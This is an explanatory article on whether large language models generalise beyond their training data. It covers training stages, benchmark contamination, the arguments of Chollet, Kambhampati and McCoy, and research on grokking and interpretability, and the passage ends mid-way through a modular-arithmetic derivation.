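# Whether AI systems generalise beyond their training examples, and what learning from demonstrations can and cannot give

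## What it means to generalise beyond the training examples

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to deal correctly with cases that were not among its training examples. Every useful model has it to some degree. A spam filter that recognised only the messages it was trained on, for example, would catch almost nothing. Researchers disagree about how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generalise. Some think the models reproduce the kinds of task in their training data with the details changed. Others think enough varied training gives a model general procedures that also work on tasks it was not trained for.

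The two camps often draw opposite conclusions from the same test results, largely because "new" can mean several different things and outsiders can rarely check whether a test was new in any sense.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average penalty is called the loss. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026),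 a form required by EU law, puts the training text for Claude Opus 5 in the largest size category, more than 10 trillion tokens.

Early pretrained models continued text and had no built-in way to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning gives them one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls it the simplest method for adapting a model to desired tasks. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model further on those pairs. Only the data differ from pretraining, since the next-token loss stays the same, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, explains.

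Both of these stages learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or another system doing a task. Training a system to do what a demonstrator did is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation. For example, a robotics engineer might steer an arm by hand, record the camera image and motor command at each instant, and train a network to produce the command from the image. Pretraining has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A demonstration that changes the weights is called a training demonstration, while one that a user puts in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, is called a prompt example.

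In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. In the newer variant with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule sets the score, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer. A simulated task built for this purpose, with an automatic score, is called an RL environment. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes.

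In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the model the right steps. But the model has usually been trained by imitation first, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds. A common measure for testing this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model rarely solves a problem on the first try before reinforcement learning, but nearly always solves it within a hundred tries, it could already produce the solution.

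In practice, training has more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers publish its training data, covers pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, preference tuning (on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, in that order.

### The statistical sense, and its limit

A model's training distribution is the range of examples it trained on and how often each kind occurs. Statisticians ask whether a model that performs well on its training examples also performs well on new samples from the same distribution. The standard test is an easy one, in which researchers shuffle the data, train the model on one part and measure its performance on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report that for decades researchers expected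 little more than this from a language test.

Scores on such tests rose fast. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks from 2018, they went from 60–70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, as Hupkes and colleagues report, other studies found that high-scoring models failed on a different genre, on longer sentences or on a slightly different wording of the same problem. Some models relied on shortcuts that worked equally well on the training and test data, which a random split cannot expose. In one task, the model had to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first. It could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone, because a word such as "not" tended to go with the label "contradiction".

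The loss weights each case by how often it occurs in the training distribution, so cases that never occur there do not affect it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated the effect with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on strings such as *aabb* and *aaabbb*, which have equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s and never have an *a* after a *b*. Then they gave it openings such as *abaa*, which already break the second rule and so had probability zero in training. The model still produced equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s in 43.7% of cases. The researchers also trained two more models with an extra signal that pushed one towards the equal-numbers rule and the other away from it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the openings that broke the second rule.

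This is a toy example, and 43.7% is far from mastery. But models of any size can score perfectly on samples from the training distribution and still behave differently from one another on other inputs. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the behaviour that emerges to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. So although language models generalise well in the statistical sense, that does not settle the dispute.

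### Five ways a sum can be new

Suppose a developer trains a model on 7,000 of the 8,100 (90 × 90) possible sums of two two-digit numbers. The developer could then test the model in at least five ways.

| Test | Question | Right answer | What training lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | 47 + 38 | 85 | This particular pair |
| Altered rule | 47 + 38, in base 9 | 86 | The counting system |
| Greater length | 4,738,205,916 + 2,519,867,340 | 7,258,073,256 | Numbers with more than two digits |
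| Combination | A shop sells 47 pears before noon and 38 after, at 2 euros each. What does it take in? | 170 euros | The sum as one step among several |
| Invented operation | *a* ◇ *b* means "add, then reverse the digits". What is 47 ◇ 38? | 58 | The operation |

The unseen pair is the statistical case. It belongs to the same task type (a family of problems that one procedure solves) as the training sums. A model could answer correctly without having that procedure, by estimating from similar sums. For example, it could guess that 47 + 38 is 85 because 47 + 37 is 84 and 47 + 39 is 86.

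In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus eight is fifteen, which is one nine and six units, so the answer ends in 6 and a 1 moves to the next column. A model that ignores the instruction will answer 85. The tester has to choose numbers that make at least one column reach nine, because otherwise the two systems give the same answer (23 + 14 is 37 in both). Tests on altered tasks, which recur throughout this debate, all keep the surface of the task and change a rule.

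Ten-digit sums test length generalisation, the solving of problems that need more steps than any in training. The model has to apply the same rule as before, but ten times in a row, and there are some 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, too many to memorise. Hupkes and colleagues write the distribution of questions *x* and answers *y* as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*). Longer numbers change *p*(*x*), the questions that come up, while a switch to base 9 changes *p*(*y*|*x*), the answer that belongs to a given pair of numerals.

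The pear problem requires composition, which means combining skills learned separately to do something never shown as a whole. It is a fair test only if the model has also learned elsewhere to read little stories and to multiply by a price. Otherwise, the tester can't learn from a wrong answer whether the model can combine skills.

To use the invented operation ◇, the model must rely on in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. It loses what it learned when the conversation ends, whereas continual learning would let it acquire lasting knowledge and skills after training. The number of prompt examples it needs before it gets ◇ right reflects its sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

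Researchers call a test case out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent in the training distribution. Four of the five tests are out-of-distribution, each in a different respect, so the claim that "models fail out-of-distribution" means little unless it specifies the respect. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, wants to drop the yes-or-no label. Current models answer correctly when a user misspells a question or words it in a way nobody has before, so on this account it is more useful to measure how far from its training a model can still be right.

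### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics often say that models "only interpolate". In everyday use, interpolation means estimating between known points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at eight and at ten can interpolate to estimate it at nine. Estimating it at midnight would be extrapolation, which is riskier.

The usual way to make this precise is to treat each example as a point in space and take the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all (in a plane, the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points). A new case inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation. This idea looks promising for the addition model, whose training pairs fill a square from 10 to 99 on each side. The pair (47, 38) lies well inside the square, and a pair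 of ten-digit numbers lies far outside it.

But the definition breaks down for data such as images, which have thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value. A point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction. This rarely happens in two dimensions, but in thousands it happens with nearly every new image. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions: as *d* grows, a new point almost certainly lands outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For *d* = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples.

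The three researchers also tested real image collections, because photographs are not spread evenly through a ball. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the researchers used more pixels. The share also fell quickly when they replaced the pixels with a trained network's internal description of each image. With 10 numbers picked at random from such a description, about 90% of test images from the large photo collection ImageNet lay inside the hull; with 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Yet image classifiers work very well on these pictures. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

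An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional data force a model to extrapolate even on samples from its own training distribution. A later paper, *Over-parameterization* (2022), agrees that test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data but calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited". This is a useful correction, because an image outside the hull need not be far outside it.

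The geometric definition can also count a new task as interpolation. The base 9 question is a new task, even though its pair, (47, 38), is in the middle of the training square. Read geometrically, the claim that a model "only interpolates" is false of nearly every model that handles images. But most sceptics are talking about types of task, and mean that models do well near the kinds of problem they trained on. Testing that claim requires knowing which kinds those were.

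### Who knows what was in the training data?

Hardly anyone outside the companies that build the leading models knows what was in their training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld many details, including how it had built the dataset, as IEEE Spectrum's *Top AI Shops Fail Transparency Test* reported at the time. Disclosure has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results.

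New laws require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these contain little that would show whether a model generalises beyond its training examples. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) quotes the Act's standard that the summary be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Anthropic's summary accordingly lists software code, mathematical data, synthetic text and "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". A reader can't tell from this list whether Claude Opus 5 was trained on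 ten sums in base 9 or ten million. The AI Accountability Lab's site *GPAI Training Transparency* grades Anthropic's summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+.

Keeping test problems secret helps prevent contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. If a test is contaminated, a model that correctly answers 85 to 47 + 38 may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out. Developers filter their data for copies of known tests, but the filters mostly look for matching text. They would miss "Ann had 47 pears and bought 38 more", even though a model that learns to solve that problem can also solve the test item.

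Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such disguised copies, which they call semantic duplicates, in the open training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

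Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect a benchmark score. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on disguised copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it improved as much on the half it had seen no copies of. Its score on a related detective-story benchmark did not improve. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new problems from the same test but not to other tests. If it is common, a high score can mislead even when the test items themselves were never in the training data.

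It is uncertain how common this is. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective stories to begin with, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence. The gain from the Python exercises did carry over to a separate coding test, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. A further experiment used four duplicates of each copied problem per 10,000 training examples, a rate meant to be realistic, and still found gains of 10 to 11 points on MuSR problems that had not been copied. But the team copied 125 problems at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training mix.

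### Four views and six questions

Four positions have formed around these difficulties, and some people hold more than one of them.

- Models reproduce familiar kinds of task, and their success falls away as a problem departs from the types in the training data.
- Varied training produces general procedures, because at sufficient scale a procedure fits the data better than a store of cases.
- Each ability needs its own training data, so that models improve where developers supply examples or RL environments and stay weak elsewhere.
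- Imitation alone cannot discover, since a learner that only copies has no means of finding what no demonstrator has shown.

They part on six questions that evidence can bear on.

1. Can a learner outdo the demonstrators it learned from?
2. Does a skill survive when someone alters a familiar task, as with the sum in base 9?
3. Do learned skills combine in ways that no training example showed?
4. Does reinforcement learning add abilities, or does it bring out ones that pretraining had already put there?
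5. Can a model learn an unfamiliar task on the spot, from the prompt alone?
6. What do the recent AI solutions to open research problems show, given that no one could have put a finished answer in the training data?

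## The view that models reproduce familiar kinds of task

Supporters of this view think a language model's skill at each kind of task depends on how much of that kind it trained on. A model could therefore add almost perfectly in base 10 and still fail in base 9, whereas a person who can add in base 10 can usually do both after learning how base 9 works. Supporters can still accept that models are impressive. The training data of a leading model cover so many kinds of task that users rarely ask for anything else, so a model that had learned only those kinds would seem to most people to have general ability.

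### Skill bought with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, makes the most careful argument for suspicion. He says that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding training data or priors (built-in knowledge). A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks, whereas a chess program can play equally well and be useless at everything else.

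AI researchers commonly complain that whenever a computer masters something, critics use this kind of reasoning to decide that it never required intelligence, a pattern they call the "AI effect". Chollet replies that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, since a chess program is a product of the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. He argues that no single skill demonstrates intelligence except the ability to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks.

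Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the test. Suppose two models both get 95% of base 9 sums right, after one practised on ten million such sums and the other on ten. They are equally skilled, but if they started with similar knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by his definition.

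His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. When engineers train a network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished player is the skill program, a fixed record of what the system learned. A language model is hard to classify this way because it is a finished product, like the player, but can also learn in context.

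Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise:

- A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every position does not generalise at all, because nothing new can happen to it.
- Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, as when an image classifier labels new photographs of cats and dogs. This is the statistical sense of the word.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the developers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
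- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything met before. In 2019 he credited only humans, and possibly some other animals, with this.

Chollet adds that a situation can be new to the system without being new to its developers. Developers who know which tasks are in a test can prepare the system for them, and then a good score partly measures the developers' foresight. He wants tests that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and he built the ARC puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI series, for that purpose.

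The definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, though it accepts that the efficiency is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class, in which case developers can train models for that aptitude too.

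### Programs, retrieval and parrots

Chollet's 2019 paper was about AI in general. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) describes what he thinks a language model has learned. He starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google program that turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers that places the word in a space. Its developers noticed that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point near "queen", although nobody had trained the program to do this. Chollet thinks large language models contain millions of such transformations, most of them much more complicated, and he calls them vector programs.

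In this view, a prompt works like a search query over a store of programs. If a user asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" select a program, and the poem and the name Shakespeare are its inputs. Unlike an ordinary database, the store is continuous. Any two programs have others between them that blend the two, so users can retrieve more than the model was trained on, although some of it will be wrong. This view also explains why small changes in wording affect the quality of an answer, since each wording selects a slightly different program. Chollet presents this as one useful mental model among several.

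Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word instead of returning exact records as a database does. The model can therefore produce new text, but it can't be relied on to repeat a text exactly. Kambhampati compares the models to job candidates who hear the old interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" A good answer once revealed something about the candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions. His group found that GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, and that its accuracy collapsed when they renamed the blocks and the actions, a change that doesn't affect ordinary planning software.

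Kambhampati still thinks models are useful for proposing plans if separate software checks them. When his group had models check their own plans, the results got worse, because the models rejected good plans and accepted bad ones. He is also wary of human help, because someone who knows the right plan and keeps prompting until the model produces it may be guiding the model to the answer. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, was similarly reacting to the people who questioned him.

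Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also draws on the counting horse. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" and would study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. Her concern is that a correct benchmark answer to a familiar question does not show how the system reached it. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes her as saying that the core of understanding is "doing the right thing in a new situation". In the same article, she and Martha Lewis report that GPT models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, while people still did well.

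The best-known slogan for these views is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the dangers of ever larger language models. They claimed that a model strings words together according to how words tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They did not claim that models only repeat sentences from their training data, and they did not measure how well skills carry over to new tasks.

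Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take the paper to suggest that models merely produce the most likely next token, and they think a simple example refutes this. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, because each earlier answer is one more than the true sum, even though the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11. The example does refute the idea that models just repeat frequent phrases. But it doesn't show that models do more than predict, because 12 is the most likely continuation of the whole prompt for anyone who has spotted the pattern, and good prediction can require spotting such patterns. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take a middle position, that models extrapolate from their training data and use the prompt to select what to extrapolate from.

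### What next-word prediction should leave behind

Most of these accounts describe models without predicting how much worse they should do on one task than on another. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived testable predictions. Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it. They reason about models as a biologist might about a species. Birds that bury seeds for the winter tend to have good spatial memory, and by the same reasoning a system trained to predict internet text should have traits shaped by that task.

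Their first prediction is that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, simply because they have trained on more examples. The second is less obvious. It says that models will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and likelihood should play no part. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

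The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model could determine exactly which answer fitted, every wrong answer would score zero on the first factor and the second would not matter. But trained networks can rarely do this, so several candidates score above zero on the first factor, and the more common ones gain an advantage.

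GPT-4 made an error of just this kind. It had to decode a sentence beginning "Sorry, Annathon writes", and it produced "Sorry, Annabeth writes". Suppose the coded letters fit "Annathon" six times better in the model's estimate, but "Annabeth" is a hundred times more common in text. Then "Annabeth" wins by 100 to 6. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

The sentence was in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, for example, "How" becomes "Ipx". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but some appear online much more often than others. A shift of 13 is popular on forums for hiding spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example. McCoy and colleagues counted the shifts in a large collection of web text, then tested GPT-4 on all 25 with the same 100 news sentences, each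 time telling it the shift and giving it an example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, which are rarer. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3 or 13. When GPT-4 failed, it often wrote something fluent but unrelated. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

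To test the second prediction, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and made the sentences stranger. They replaced some words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its results on other tasks also depended on how common the task was:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
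|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

The last row is a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and the gap almost disappears for that pair.

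McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the hard ones. They mostly asked for an answer without prompting the model to work step by step. This is fair for comparing tasks, but it means we can't conclude from GPT-4's 2% accuracy that the model had no way to decode a shift of 2.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of that in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They gave many of the same problems to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. On second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, o1 scored 99.9%.

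o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the problems harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same, but it used about the same number for both versions of three other pairs of tasks.

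GPT-4 behaved as though each shift were a separate task. A person who decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 but only 2% with a shift of 2 would not seem to understand the cipher. By contrast, the results for o1 are consistent with the model applying a general procedure imperfectly, with errors that tend towards likely text.

Both models are now outdated, and their scores are little guide to what current systems can do. But even their weakness on rare shifts may have been partly due to the instructions they were given. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating better prompts, found its largest gains on the less common shifts, possibly because the new prompts explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4o got worse on a shift of 10.

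### Where the view stands in 2026

Chollet has publicly changed his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-like breadth. In 2024 he said on a podcast that large language models were a dead end on the road to AGI. In spring 2026, top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unexplained games, and he said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under standard conditions, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François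 Chollet* repeated the 2024 remark in October 2026, after his forecast had changed.

So his prediction about pace failed, by his own account. Whether the "dead end" claim also failed is less clear, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, has praised how efficiently Astra learns new environments, and such efficiency is close to meeting his definition. But the definition also takes account of priors and earlier experience, and outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra practised on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports ARC Prize's caution that closed, predictable puzzle worlds lack much of the real world's complexity.

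Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks are reliable only near their training examples and that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive. He also feels vindicated, because Astra kept compact symbolic notes on the games as it played. He considers its robustness the key question and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

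Whether Marcus was vindicated depends on where the notes came from. If OpenAI's engineers designed a symbolic component, he was right about what was missing. If a trained network learned to write such notes by itself, that would be better evidence for his opponents, who expect general methods to emerge from training.

The prediction that models would remain unable to do rare versions of simple tasks has also failed, although *Embers of Autoregression* did not make that prediction. The claim that models do worse on rare versions than on common ones has held up better. McCoy and colleagues found that every model they tested, including o1, did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Chollet's point that enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce a high score without broad generalisation also stands, and no high score can refute it.

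### Can the view be refuted?

A supporter can protect this view from any result by broadening what counts as "familiar". They can say that any problem a model solves must have resembled something in its training data, and that any problem it fails must have been too new. Models clearly can combine things that never appeared together in training, so "familiar" has to include some recombinations. But if it includes every recombination of everything people have written, however abstract, hardly any task falls outside it. Even an AI proof of an open problem would count as familiar, because it uses known mathematics.

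*Embers of Autoregression* avoids this problem by measuring familiarity with counts from web text, which did not depend on how the models performed. The results could therefore have contradicted its prediction. The counts predicted almost no gap in the number-sorting test, which distinguishes this theory from one that merely expects models to fail at unusual things. The evidence is weaker because the counts came from a public collection, not from GPT-4's training data. In that collection 13 was by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suspect that its training data had a different mix.

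Evidence could refute only part of Kambhampati's position. Renaming the blocks was a real test because a model could have passed it. But he also says that if fine-tuning on planning problems improved a model's plans, it would only have turned planning into retrieval from memory. That may be true of a particular model, but a supporter who says it of every trained model is assuming that training cannot produce a planner. The claim needs a further test, such as whether the fine-tuned model can also solve problems with the names changed.

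Chollet describes a model as a store of programs that it can blend, and it is an open question how much the blends can differ from the stored programs. If a model can only blend programs that are close together, it should fail on tasks that need a new procedure. If it can combine stored programs into almost any procedure, Chollet's view no longer conflicts with the view that models learn general procedures.

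A fall in accuracy on an altered task is also weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because people's accuracy can fall too. Chollet himself notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, and do worse at it than a simple rule of thumb. Few would conclude from this that people only retrieve routes they have seen before. The size of the fall matters, and so does whether it shrinks when the solver has time to think, as it did between GPT-4 and o1.

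A stronger test would use a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could count the examples of each task type and publish the accuracy they expect on each before running the model. High accuracy on task types with almost no examples and no similar types in the data would count against the view.

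## The view that varied training produces general procedures

Supporters of this view accept that a network can memorise examples and often starts by doing so. They think that once the examples are numerous and varied enough, learning a procedure works better, because a procedure that produces the answers takes up less of the network than the answers themselves. For example, a model could memorise a few hundred sums, but if it trained on many sums from recipes, tax forms and physics homework, it would run short of capacity and could lower its loss further by learning to add.

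Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models "learn their own strategies to solve problems" during training, rather than having them written in by developers, and that developers don't understand most of these strategies. The best evidence for the view therefore comes from researchers who have examined the internals of trained networks to find out what they learned.

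### The compression argument

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other number in place of 12. Modulo 113, there are 113 numbers and 12,769 possible pairs to add.

A learner could store the answer to each pair. Picking one answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), so *n* stored answers take 6.8 × *n* bits. That is about 26,000 bits for 30% of the table and 87,000 for all of it. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" has the same length however many pairs there are. If the rule takes *R* bits, it needs less space than the stored answers once 6.8 × *n* is greater than *R*. The rule also gives the right answer for pairs outside the training data, so a learner that saves space by using it also generalises.

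Language models have good reason to economise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so that a model could only lower its loss by storing them. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. One real model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well, but nothing like two-thousandfold. (The models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, so the figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation.)

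When Morris and colleagues switched to real web text, their models stored details of individual passages until the training set outgrew their capacity. With larger training sets, the models stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. One explanation they give is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages.

However, the argument shows only that a short rule would be more efficient, not that training will find it. Training lowers the loss in small steps rather than searching all possible programs for the shortest one, and a network can settle on a stored table even when a one-line formula would work. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this in *Grokking*, when they trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations modulo 97. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network memorised its training examples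 but didn't generalise beyond them in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Compression can also lead to a rule of thumb that works for most training examples, because such a rule is short too, and adding a few stored exceptions may take less capacity than learning the full procedure. So the compression argument makes general procedures plausible but doesn't guarantee them for any particular task.

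### A network that memorises first

Power and colleagues had more success with simpler operations. They showed a network some of the entries in an operation's table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number was given an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not know in advance that 7 comes after 6. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps but made very little progress on the other half for 100,000 steps. Then it improved, and by about a million steps it was almost perfect on the other half too.

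The researchers called this late improvement "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. It surprised people because the network already had almost every training answer right, and developers would normally stop training at that point. But the researchers chose this run's settings to bring out the delay. With more training examples, accuracy on the two halves tended to rise together.

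Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could solve nearly all of the other 70%. They examined its weights and found that it added numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle.

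Adding 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock illustrates the method. Each hour is a turn of *w* = 30°.

1. The network turns each number into an angle and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Nine o'clock is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five o'clock is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. It combines these four numbers to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

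   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

   The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, which is two o'clock. The "subtract 12" step has taken care of itself, because going past the top of a circle brings you back to the start.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches the total:

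   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

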